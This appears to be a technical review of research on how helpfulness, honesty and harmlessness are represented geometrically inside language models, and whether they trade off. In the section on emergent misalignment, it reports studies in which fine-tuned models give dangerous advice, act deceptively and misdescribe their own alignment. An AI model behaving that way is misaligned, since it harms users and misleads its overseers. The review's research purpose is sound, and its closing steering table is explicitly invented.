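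This baseline is too narrow for real activations, which vary mostly along a small number of directions. Ying and colleagues' data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed several baselines for Olmo 3 7B. Unrelated directions had a cosine of about 0.012 if every dimension varied equally. When the random directions had the same covariance as the activations, the 95th percentile of the cosine was 0.070. At the token where the chat format ends and the model's reply begins, the activations had only about 15 effective dimensions, and the 95th percentile rose to 0.41. An angle of 66° or 114° at that token would therefore be unremarkable, though far outside the simple baseline.

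Errors in estimating two directions usually push their cosine towards 0. Researchers can correct for this by splitting the data in half, extracting each direction once from each half, and measuring how well the two versions agree, which gives the direction's reliability. The corrected cosine is the measured one divided by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two directions. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a measured cosine of −0.2 (102°) would become −0.4 (114°). Reblitz-Richardson found reliabilities of 0.99 for refusal directions extracted from 400 refused and 400 accepted prompts, so the correction hardly mattered there, but it could matter for an aim with a few noisy examples.

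### Which inner product to use

Since training doesn't fix the angles at a model's final layer, Park and colleagues proposed a principle for choosing them. Concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and its grammatical gender, should be perpendicular. Their causal inner product for the vectors that represent output words is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where Σ is the covariance of those vectors over the whole vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure called whitening, which multiplies every vector by Σ^(−1/2) and then uses the ordinary inner product. Whitening makes the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

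Differences between activations need to be weighted by Σ instead of Σ⁻¹, because a change of coordinates that stretches the word vectors has to shrink the activations to leave the output unchanged. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses this weighting.

The choice of inner product can change the sign of the cosine between two directions. Suppose the directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and Σ is a diagonal covariance matrix with variances of 4 and 1. The ordinary inner product puts them at 90°, which makes them separable. Weighting by Σ⁻¹ gives a cosine of (0.25 − 1)/(0.25 + 1) = −0.6, or 127°, so they are opposed. Weighting by Σ gives (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, or 53°, so they overlap.

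There is some evidence about which inner product is more useful for comparing probes. Ying and colleagues weighted the inner product by the covariance of the test activations, which gives the Mahalanobis cosine. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of truth worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A follow-up with 24 datasets, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), found that the weighted measure accounted for at least 93% in every condition, while the ordinary one fell as low as 6%. The ordinary cosine counts thousands of dimensions in which the data barely varies and which cannot affect the probe's readings. But the result was weaker, at 79%, for difference-in-means directions, which most studies of the three aims use. The angle alone can't establish a conflict between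 aims if the conflict appears under one reasonable inner product and disappears under another.

### The angles among helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Ma and colleagues measured all three pairs of aims directly in six Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each aim, they ran each question and its answer through the model together and trained a separate probe on every attention head's activation at the last token. They used TruthfulQA for honesty, about 49,000 single-turn HH-RLHF examples for harmlessness, and HelpSteer2 for helpfulness, contrasting answers that people had rated 4 out of 4 with those rated 0 or 1. They also probed for coherence, complexity and verbosity.

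Few attention heads carried much information about the aims. In Qwen3-8B, under 3% of heads reached 80% accuracy for harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty, and most of the best ones were in the middle layers.

To test whether the model used these heads, Ma and colleagues effectively switched off the top 15% for each aim by multiplying their output by a factor such as 0.001. Another language model then judged the answers. The table gives the share of acceptable answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

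| Test | Unmodified model | Random 15% of heads off | Top 15% for the aim off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (JailbreakBench) | 44% | 35% | 20% |
| Honesty (TruthfulQA) | 61% | 41% | 14% |
| Helpfulness (HelpSteer2) | 85% | 77% | 34% |

Switching off the selected heads did significantly more damage than switching off randomly chosen ones, over repeated random draws. This was true for honesty and helpfulness in all six models, and for harmlessness in four. The harmlessness judge counted an answer as safe if it avoided responding to the harmful request, so the harmlessness score mostly measures refusal. Switching off the heads for one aim also damaged the other two.

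Ma and colleagues argue that these heads don't matter for language in general, because switching them off left the models' predictions of ordinary text unchanged. On one collection of text, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.14 on their measure of prediction error whether they switched off the selected heads, random heads or none. These identical scores are surprising, because switching off random heads lowered the same model's TruthfulQA score by 20 points. The heads may not have actually been switched off in the test on ordinary text.

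They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each aim in each head and measured the angles in heads that ranked in the top 15% for both aims of a pair. These are the mean angles, with the number of shared heads in brackets:

| Model | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Harmlessness and honesty | Helpfulness and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64° (86) | 94° (95) | 84° (89) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66° (50) | 94° (60) | 83° (53) |
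| Qwen3-8B | 72° (105) | 87° (116) | 80° (117) |
| Qwen3-4B | 69° (99) | 89° (116) | 79° (106) |

Helpfulness and harmlessness, the pair that researchers most often describe as opposed, overlap in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, their mean cosine across 86 heads is about 0.44 (an angle of about 64°). This cosine is five standard deviations above the simple baseline for a single 128-dimensional head. Chance can't explain the overlap, but general answer quality could. HelpSteer2's high ratings and HH-RLHF's preferences may both favour better-written answers, although many of the replies preferred as harmless were failed ones. Measuring the angle between harmlessness and coherence would help test this explanation. If that angle were also about 64°, the overlap would probably reflect answer quality.

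In the main text, Ma and colleagues name helpfulness and honesty as the pair closest to perpendicular, but in the appendix they name harmlessness and honesty. The table supports the appendix, since the angles for harmlessness and honesty are within 5° of 90° in every model, while those for helpfulness and honesty are 6° to 11° away.

The evidence for opposition between harmlessness and honesty is weak. The angles average 94° in the two Llama models and 87° and 89° in the two Qwen models, so whether the average is above or below 90° depends on the model family. Ma and colleagues describe the heads with angles between 90° and 120° as a small subset, but the median in both Llama models is also above 90°, so more than half of the shared heads are above it, most by only a few degrees. The angles in Llama 3.1 8B have a standard deviation of 8.7°, about the same as for random directions in a 44-dimensional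 space. It would be unsurprising for activations in a 128-dimensional head to have that many effective dimensions. Differences in topic and format among the three datasets may also have moved the angles closer to 90°.

Another difficulty is that Ma and colleagues measured the angles inside heads, where training doesn't fix them any more than it does at the final layer. This is because the matrix that carries a head's output to the residual stream can undo any change of coordinates inside the head. Passing each direction through that matrix and measuring the angles in the residual stream would avoid the problem.

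Ma and colleagues also tried to improve the aims together by steering. In each selected head they added

α × σ × (weighted sum of the directions for the chosen aims),

where α sets the strength and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along the combined direction. Every aim had equal weight, and the combination included coherence, complexity and verbosity. On 200 BeaverTails questions, Llama 3.1 8B gained 6 points on harmlessness, 2 on honesty and 6 on helpfulness. On 200 HH-RLHF questions it gained 4 points on harmlessness but lost 4 on helpfulness. Qwen3-8B lost harmlessness on both sets, by 6 and 4 points, and gained on the other two aims.

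The angles don't predict this pattern. Harmlessness fell in Qwen3-8B, where all three pairs of directions overlap on average, and rose in Llama 3.1 8B, where harmlessness and honesty are slightly opposed. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so many of the changes could be noise. Either way, they are poor evidence that an angle near 90° indicates a tension in behaviour.

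Ma and colleagues prove that combined steering improves every aim if the aims share few heads and their directions don't conflict much. The first assumption fits poorly with their own counts. The top 15% of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B is about 154 heads, and each pair of aims shares 86 to 95 of them, which is more than half. Two sets of that size picked at random would share about 23.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

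A "harmlessness" direction could reflect the model's recognition of harm or its tendency to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that these differ, by examining activations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then wrongly refused or complied. At the last token of the full prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

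Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show how the two differ. The main causal test in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore appends a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A model that judges the prompt harmful must then answer with a word of agreement. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". The model generally kept answering "No" when the refusal direction was added, so its judgement of the request had not changed.

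The angle between the harm and refusal directions changes from layer to layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the directions peaked around layer 12, where they were nearly parallel. By layer 27 they were nearly perpendicular. Whether the model appears to distinguish harm from refusal therefore depends on which layer a researcher examines.

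Harmfulness also has more than one direction. Maruyama and Pace extracted directions for seven kinds of harm and found that those for violence, financial crime and drug offences were fairly close together, while the one for privacy violations stayed separate throughout training. The angle between helpfulness and harmlessness could therefore depend on which harms are in the data.

Knowing when these directions form helps show whether a conflict comes from training. In Olmo 3, Reblitz-Richardson found that a set of three directions for moral content had settled by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the set by about 40°, and later stages barely changed it. The refusal direction formed mostly in post-training. The base model had only a weak forerunner of it. The cosine between the two was 0.155, about twice the matched baseline, and it did not grow during late pretraining.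 If helpfulness opposes refusal inside a model like this, post-training probably created the opposition. The model's earlier ability to recognise harm may relate to helpfulness quite differently.

### Whether safety can be separated from usefulness

If safety occupied its own region inside a model, developers could protect that region while they trained the model for other things. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find one.

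Ponkshe and colleagues began with weights rather than activations. They took the directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights most, which earlier work had treated as a safety subspace. They then trained the models further on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in this subspace. This made the maths training more useful and the harmful training more harmful than keeping equally large changes from random subspaces did. They concluded that the subspace contains directions in which any training has a large effect.

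They also mixed 20% harmful examples into the maths data and removed the part of the change that lay in the supposed safety subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. If the subspace had been specific to safety, removing that part should have affected harmfulness much more than maths.

For activations, they compared the subspaces containing most of the variation for maths problems and for two sets of harmful prompts. Their overlap measure is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For random subspaces, it equals the larger subspace's dimension divided by that of the whole space, so 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space overlap by 0.1. The maths and harmful subspaces overlapped more than random ones would, and sometimes more than the two harmful subspaces overlapped with each other.

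This doesn't contradict the evidence for harmfulness and refusal directions. Two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 99 directions overlap by 0.99, yet the remaining direction could perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A comparison of the most variable directions can easily miss a low-variance one, and Reblitz-Richardson found that Olmo's refusal direction was in the lowest tenth by variance. Ponkshe and colleagues rule out, at least for these models, a large region used for safety and nothing else. They measured usefulness by accuracy on school maths problems, so the result concerns capability more than helpfulness in the 2021 sense. The overlap also doesn't show that safety and usefulness oppose each other, since the same weights can serve both without one harming the other.

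### Emergent misalignment as evidence for a shared axis

Emergent misalignment damages several aims at once. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also began to give dangerous advice and act deceptively on topics unrelated to programming. Training on other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, has similar effects. This joint damage suggests that the aims share an axis, perhaps a general representation of good and bad behaviour. If the aims opposed one another, training against harmlessness might improve another aim.

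The best evidence for such an axis comes from Soligo and colleagues, who trained copies of one model on different kinds of bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the misalignment directions from these copies had cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one such direction from the activations cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. The same paper notes that the directions may agree because every copy started from the same model. Also, because bad medical advice is false, unhelpful and harmful at once, a direction drawn from it can't show whether the model represents these faults separately.

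Later work found that the agreement depends on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* extracted directions from two 32-billion-parameter models. The directions from advice and general chat resembled one another, but at every layer they had low and sometimes negative cosines with the directions from code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on other data *increased* its misalignment.

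Hunter, in a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, compared six versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found three clusters. The directions for medical advice from two independent training runs had a cosine of 0.85, and the directions for risky financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.75. The third cluster contained models trained on profanity and on malicious answers. Its average direction was 100.2° from the medical one, well outside the simple baseline for 4,096 dimensions. Hunter interprets this as evidence of independent mechanisms, but the models in these two clusters came from different research groups, so differences in training could account for part of the angle. The profanity-trained models were verbally aggressive but mostly kept giving useful information, so their misalignment damaged harmlessness more than helpfulness.

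Honesty can also vary separately from harmlessness. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice picked the misaligned description in 96–100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always picked the aligned one, although they answered 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions harmfully at least once in ten attempts. All six models had become harmful, but only three described themselves accurately. In a preliminary analysis of activations, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model. A single axis of good and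 bad behaviour can't account for that, although the aims could still share part of their representation.

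## How much tradeoff an angle implies

A developer can't tell from an angle how much of one aim a model would lose by gaining in another. If harmlessness and honesty really are 94° apart in a model, the loss could be large or trivial. Young derives a formula that turns angles into tradeoffs and applies it first to safety and capability, then to pairs of aims such as harmlessness and helpfulness.

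### From an angle to a frontier

Young assumes that training shifts a model's activations at one layer by a vector δ. The safety direction is a unit vector v, and the capability direction is a unit vector c, along which a small shift raises the capability score fastest. The changes in safety and capability are dot products:

ΔS = v · δ and ΔC = c · δ.

The shift's length is at most B, a budget that stands in for the KL penalty in RLHF. The frontier is the largest ΔS that training can reach for each value of ΔC, and deriving it takes five steps.

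1. Only the part of δ that lies in the plane of v and c affects either score, so the problem has two dimensions however wide the model is.
2. Choose axes in that plane so that c = (1, 0) and v = (cos α, sin α), where α is the angle between them.
3. If the shift is (x, y), then ΔC = x and ΔS = x·cos α + y·sin α.
4. The budget requires x² + y² ≤ B², so for a given ΔC the largest possible y is √(B² − ΔC²).
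5. Substituting these values gives

ΔS = ΔC·cos α + sin α·√(B² − ΔC²).

The first term is the side effect of the capability change on safety, and the second is the most safety that the rest of the budget can add. Suppose α is 60° and B is 1. If capability stays the same, safety can rise by 0.87. If capability rises by 0.5, safety can rise by 1, the most the budget allows. Larger capability gains reduce the possible safety gain, which falls to 0.5 at ΔC = 1. Young calls the whole curve a Pareto frontier, but only the stretch from ΔC = B·cos α to ΔC = B fits the usual definition, because everywhere else on the curve both scores can still rise.

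Young describes the tradeoff as vanishing at 90°, which is true in the sense that maximising safety leaves capability unchanged. But training may move the model only so far, so if safety and capability gain equally, each gains 0.71 instead of 1. A weaker KL penalty would loosen that limit and raise both gains.

### Coupling and opposition

Young defines the alignment tax rate as

τ = ‖P_C v‖²,

where P_C v is the part of the safety direction that lies in the capability subspace, the space spanned by all the capability directions. With one capability, τ is simply cos²α. If training must leave every capability unchanged, the largest possible safety gain is B√(1 − τ).

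Squaring the cosine discards its sign, so τ measures how tightly safety and capability are coupled, but not whether they oppose each other. The table uses one capability and a budget of 1.

| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change if training maximises safety alone | Largest equal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
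| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The tax rate is the same at 60° and 120°, but safety training raises capability at 60° and lowers it at 120°. The paper's wording obscures this difference. Young calls the tradeoff at 0° "linear and unavoidable", and writes that when τ = 1 any safety gain requires a loss of capability. But at 0° the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. They are truly opposed at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. One of Young's corollaries, on "negative tax", correctly describes capability gains that add to safety.

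One of Young's examples suggests where the confusion comes from. Persuasive and manipulative writing may depend on the same skills, such as modelling what the reader believes. If v pointed towards manipulation, a small angle between v and persuasion would be a problem, because removing manipulation would also remove persuasion. But the safety direction would then be −v, which is nearly 180° from persuasion.

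With several capabilities, τ can be even more misleading. Suppose two capability directions are 120° apart and the safety direction lies midway between them, 60° from each. The safety direction lies within the capability subspace, so τ is 1, the highest possible tax. Yet a shift of length 1 along the safety direction raises both capabilities by 0.5. τ also grows as researchers count more capabilities, and it reaches 1 once their directions span the whole space. Researchers who report τ should therefore also give the signed cosine for each capability.

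### Equal gains for two and three aims

For any two aims whose directions are an angle θ apart, a shift of length 1 halfway between them is at an angle of θ/2 to each, so each aim gains cos(θ/2).

In Llama 3.1 8B, Ma and colleagues' average angle between helpfulness and harmlessness is 64°, so each could gain 0.85. Helpfulness and honesty are 84° apart and could each gain 0.74, and harmlessness and honesty are 94° apart and could each gain 0.68. Perpendicular aims could each gain 0.71, so the slight opposition between harmlessness and honesty, if real, would reduce their largest equal gain by less than 4%.

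For three aims, write the shift as a weighted sum of the three directions and choose the weights so that each aim gains exactly 1. The cosines of 64°, 94° and 84° are about 0.44, −0.07 and 0.10. The weights for harmlessness (w₁), helpfulness (w₂) and honesty (w₃) must therefore satisfy

w₁ + 0.44w₂ − 0.07w₃ = 1

0.44w₁ + w₂ + 0.10w₃ = 1

−0.07w₁ + 0.10w₂ + w₃ = 1.

The weights are about 0.84, 0.53 and 1.00. Because every direction has a dot product of 1 with the shift, the shift's squared length equals the sum of the weights, 2.37, so its length is about 1.54. Scaling it down to a budget of 1 leaves each aim with a gain of 1/1.54, or about 0.65. If the three directions were perpendicular, all the weights would be 1, the length would be √3, and each aim would gain about 0.58. With these angles, the overlap between helpfulness and harmlessness outweighs the slight opposition between harmlessness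 and honesty.

The gains also depend on how the three directions are weighted. Equal weights give gains of 0.78 for helpfulness, 0.69 for harmlessness and 0.52 for honesty. Honesty gains least because it overlaps least with the other two. A different weighting would give all three 0.65, but a developer who saw only the equal-weight results might wrongly conclude that honesty conflicts with the other aims.

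Checking the aims in pairs can also miss a conflict. If three aims are unit vectors in a plane, each 120° from the others, a shift of length 1 can improve any two of them by 0.5 each. No shift can improve all three, because the vectors sum to zero and so the three changes do too.

The 0.65 figure is only illustrative. Ma and colleagues averaged each pair's angle over a different set of attention heads, so there may be no single place in the model where the three directions have these angles. Within each pair, the angles had a standard deviation of 9° to 13°. The directions are also differences in means, whereas Young's formula requires the directions along which scores rise fastest. The gains are distances in activation space, which nobody has converted into benchmark points.

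### Holding a capability fixed

Developers often want to change two aims without changing some capability, such as reasoning. Let ρ be the cosine between the two aims, and let a and b be their cosines with the capability. After removing the capability's component from both directions, Young finds that the angle θ between them satisfies

cos θ = (ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Statisticians use the same formula for partial correlation, the correlation between two variables after controlling for a third.

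Holding a capability fixed can reduce a conflict between two aims if that capability contributes to the conflict. Suppose better reasoning makes a model more helpful but less harmless, so that reasoning has a cosine of 0.5 with helpfulness and −0.5 with harmlessness. If the two aims have a cosine of −0.25 with each other, they start about 104° apart. With reasoning fixed, the numerator of the adjusted cosine is −0.25 − (0.5 × −0.5) = 0, so the angle falls to 90° and the aims no longer oppose each other.

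Young writes that holding such a capability fixed "strictly improves" the tradeoff, but this is true only if each aim's gain is measured relative to what that aim could still achieve alone. A constraint can't make new outcomes possible. In this example, the most that both aims can gain equally is 0.61 with or without the constraint, because the better angle exactly offsets the part of each direction that the constraint removes. The constraint helps when training doesn't look for the best joint shift. Training for harmlessness alone would lower helpfulness by 0.25, but with reasoning held fixed, helpfulness would stay the same and the harmlessness gain would fall from 1 to 0.87.

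Holding constant a capability that serves both aims increases the tradeoff between them. If the aims are perpendicular and each has a cosine of 0.5 with reasoning, holding reasoning constant widens the angle between them from 90° to 109° and reduces the largest equal gain a unit step can give them from 0.71 to 0.5.

A fixed capability can worsen the conflict even when its cosines with the two aims have opposite signs, so Young's general rule that it always eases the conflict in such cases is too broad. For example, if the cosines are 0.6 and −0.05, two aims that start 120° apart end up 126° apart. In the proof, Young divides by a number below 1 and assumes that this increases the result, but it makes a negative number more negative.

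### What the formula assumes

Young reports no experiments. Young argues that the geometry fits earlier measurements of the alignment tax, as well as training methods that keep updates away from capability directions, but acknowledges that these results would fit any theory in which the amount of tradeoff can vary continuously.

The most important assumption for helpfulness and harmlessness is that a single shift represents the effect of training on every prompt. A change to the weights actually shifts the activations differently on different prompts, and Young analyses the average. If the harmlessness direction points towards refusing and the helpfulness direction points exactly the opposite way, towards answering, the formula allows no joint gain. But a model can improve on both aims by moving towards refusal on dangerous requests and towards answering on innocent ones, even if its average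 shift is zero. The same conditional rule could fit both halves of HH-RLHF. An angle therefore limits steering that adds the same vector on every prompt much more than it limits training.

Young also treats safety as a single direction, or at most a few, and accepts that some distinctions, such as telling chemistry homework from weapon synthesis, may need more directions. Ponkshe and colleagues did not find a separate safety subspace, which is another reason for caution.

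The budget is another simplification. For a small shift δ, the KL penalty is roughly ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a shift in each direction. Young replaces F with a single average value, so shifts of the same length get the same penalty in every direction. Young's formulas also work with the full matrix, but the angles must then be measured in rescaled coordinates, and rescaling can turn a separable pair of directions into an opposed one. However, an angle based on F would avoid the problem that training leaves ordinary angles partly arbitrary, because lengths measured with the Fisher matrix don't depend on the coordinates used to describe a model (*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, 2026).

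### Overlap that should shrink with size

Young's packing residual, the overlap caused by crowding, should shrink as models get wider, while the intrinsic part remains. If the unrelated capabilities have random directions, then on average

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d,

where τ₀ is the lasting part, m′ is the number of unrelated capabilities and d is the model's width. With τ₀ = 0.05 and 40 unrelated capabilities, τ would be 0.09 at a width of 1,000 and 0.06 at 4,000, and would level off near 0.05. If the number of capabilities grew in proportion to the width, however, m′/d would never shrink.

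Young proposes a test based on this. Researchers would measure each capability's tax rate (its squared cosine with safety) across a family of models of different widths. If the rate falls towards zero as width increases, crowding caused the overlap and larger models will fix it. If the rate levels off above zero, Young considers the tradeoff fundamental.

There is good evidence that crowding decreases as width (d) increases. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured the overlap between the vectors that represent output tokens in four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, as the theory predicts. But most pairs of tokens are unrelated, so the average is weak evidence about a related pair such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

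For that pair, crowding looks like a poor explanation, because the overlap in Llama 3.1 8B is far larger than chance would produce. Ma and colleagues' results also seem to plateau, since the angle differs by only 2° or 3° between the smaller and larger models in both the Llama and Qwen families. However, all four models have 128-dimensional attention heads, so the space where they measured the angles didn't grow. A proper test would need angles from the residual stream.

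Even a proper test could be hard to interpret, because correlated features can also separate as width grows. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Each network had to represent 10,000 words in far fewer dimensions. Words that often occur together received overlapping directions, which helped the network reconstruct them. For example, the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas".

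As the networks grew wider, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, even though the months were just as correlated in the text. At the same width, the directions for Roman numerals still overlapped. Clusters of related words faded between 200 and 800 dimensions, but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A falling tax rate therefore doesn't prove that two features were unrelated, and a plateau in the rate may come from the training settings instead of the task.

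*Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction but divides the cases differently. It calls interference incidental when features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, and structural when the data makes sharing natural. Under this definition, both kinds depend on the data, so different data could change either.

A more informative version of Young's test would vary only the width, keeping the data and training recipe fixed, then repeat the comparison with different weight decay and data. It would also plot the signed cosine instead of its square, since +0.4 and −0.4 both square to 0.16. A cosine that levels off at +0.4 would mean the aims keep helping each other at any size, while one that levels off at −0.4 would suggest a lasting conflict.

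### How a safe starting direction can become unsafe

Young's results hold only near the starting model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can damage safety even if its first step is perpendicular to every direction that matters for safety. The paper studies directions in the space of a model's weights instead of its activations.

Let g be the gradient of the loss for a new task, such as solving maths problems, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

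−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g.

If g is perpendicular to the safety-sensitive directions, the first term does no damage. But the gradient changes as the weights move, so H·g can point into those directions. The unsafe part of the movement then grows with t², and the safety loss, which depends on the square of that movement, grows with t⁴.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights, x and y. The loss for the new task is −x + xy, and the safety loss is proportional to y². At (0, 0) the gradient of the task loss is (−1, 0), so training at first increases x and doesn't change y. But once x is above zero, reducing y also lowers the task loss. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. Doubling t therefore makes the change in y about four times as large and the safety loss about 16 times as large. If training had changed y at a steady rate from the start, doubling t would have made the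 safety loss only four times as large.

Springer and colleagues describe this damage as structurally inevitable, but their theorem assumes that the curvature points into the sensitive directions. Their proof of the t⁴ law also omits an error term that may be as large as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The argument shows how safety could fail after a harmless-looking start, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

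The experiments don't test the curvature mechanism directly, because the curvature term required too much computation. Springer and colleagues checked whether safety depends on a small number of directions, using the Fisher matrix for 100 safe replies. Its eigenvalues did fall off sharply. But if each reply contributed one gradient, as in the paper's definition, the matrix could have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so some of this drop would occur in any model.

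They also trained two small models on seven datasets and scored the harmfulness of their replies from 1 to 5. These are the scores for Llama 3.2 3B, which started at 1.11:

| Training data | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| School maths | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Instructions selected because they weaken safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
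| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

LoRA uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. Training on summaries and maths with LoRA did no measurable harm to this model, which is evidence against the claim that damage is unavoidable.

Springer and colleagues then calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, from the change in weights ΔW after training. When they trained all the weights, the score was higher for bad advice and openly harmful answers than for ordinary data. But it didn't clearly distinguish the selected instructions from ordinary data. These instructions did great damage despite containing nothing harmful, which is the kind of case the theory is meant to explain. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness.

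### Forgetting and the Fisher matrix

Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, also use the Fisher matrix to calculate how much alignment a model loses when it learns something new. For a change δ in the weights, they estimate the loss as

½δᵀF_A δ,

where F_A is the Fisher matrix for the model's aligned behaviour. All changes that keep this loss below a chosen limit lie inside an ellipsoid, which is long in directions that hardly affect alignment and short in sensitive ones. If F_A is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a change of 0.1 costs 0.5 in the first and 0.005 in the second. The alignment tax is then the performance on the new task that a developer gives up by staying inside the ellipsoid. In tests of Llama 3 8B on 30 tasks, the formula's predictions accounted for 99.1% of the variation in how much alignment the model lost.

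This accuracy doesn't conflict with the curvature argument. Batra and colleagues' formula gives the damage from a change in the weights, while Springer and colleagues address how training produces that change. A developer could apply the formula to the first training step and predict almost no damage, then apply it to the final weights and find a large loss.

In Young's formula, ΔS can be positive or negative, which allows for training that makes a model safer. The Fisher formula doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the model already does as well as it can on alignment. Every change then either reduces alignment or leaves it the same, and δ reduces it as much as −δ does. The Fisher formula can measure how sensitive safety is to other training, but like τ it can't distinguish an aim that helps safety from one that opposes it.

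The formula also applies outside safety. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) uses it to express how much worse a network gets at any old task when it learns a new one. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy, penalizes changes to the weights that the old task depends on most. A model that becomes less harmless after training for helpfulness may therefore be forgetting its safety training as it would any other skill. If a copy given the same amount of unrelated training, such as translation, loses just as much harmlessness, forgetting is a more likely explanation than a conflict between the aims.

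## Pushing one aim inside the model and measuring the others

Researchers test whether strengthening one aim weakens another by steering the model, since the angle between the aims' directions can't show this. They add one aim's direction to the model's activations while it runs, then score its answers on all three aims.

### Filling in a table of effects

A full test has five steps:

1. Find a direction for each aim, and choose the layer using held-out data.
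2. Steer along each direction at several strengths, both towards the aim and away from it.
3. At each strength, score helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and general ability, such as maths or factual knowledge.
4. Repeat the measurements with several random directions of the same length.
5. Compare the directions at strengths that change the model's output by the same amount.

Additions of equal size can have unequal effects, so *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) sets the strength separately for each method, task and direction, and compares results at the same KL divergence from the unsteered model. A random direction may need a larger addition to reach that divergence, so the random control is worth running both at equal size and at equal divergence.

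The results for the three aims form a three-by-three table, and the controls add a row and a column. The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell shows the change in points after steering towards the aim on the left, followed by the change after steering away from it.

| Steered aim | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +10 / −11 | −1 / 0 | −9 / +7 | −1 / −1 |
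| Honesty | −7 / −6 | +8 / −12 | −6 / −7 | −7 / −8 |
| Harmlessness | −8 / +6 | 0 / −1 | +12 / −14 | −1 / −2 |
| Random direction | −1 / −1 | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | −1 / −1 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness are opposed here, because raising either one lowers the other, lowering either one raises the other, and general ability hardly changes. Steering along either direction changes honesty about as much as steering along a random direction would, which is the pattern for separability. The honesty row shows general damage, because steering either way lowers the other scores and general ability. Someone who steered only towards honesty and measured only its effect on harmlessness would see honesty rise by 8 and harmlessness fall by 6, and might wrongly report a conflict.

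Half the difference between the two numbers in a cell gives the loss from opposition, which depends on the direction of steering, and half their sum gives the loss from damage, which doesn't. For the effect of harmlessness on helpfulness, these are (−8 − 6)/2 = −7 and (−8 + 6)/2 = −1, so nearly all of the loss is opposition. For the effect of honesty on helpfulness, they are −0.5 and −6.5, so nearly all of the loss is damage. The method fails near the ends of a scale, because a model that already refuses 99% of harmful requests has almost no room to improve.

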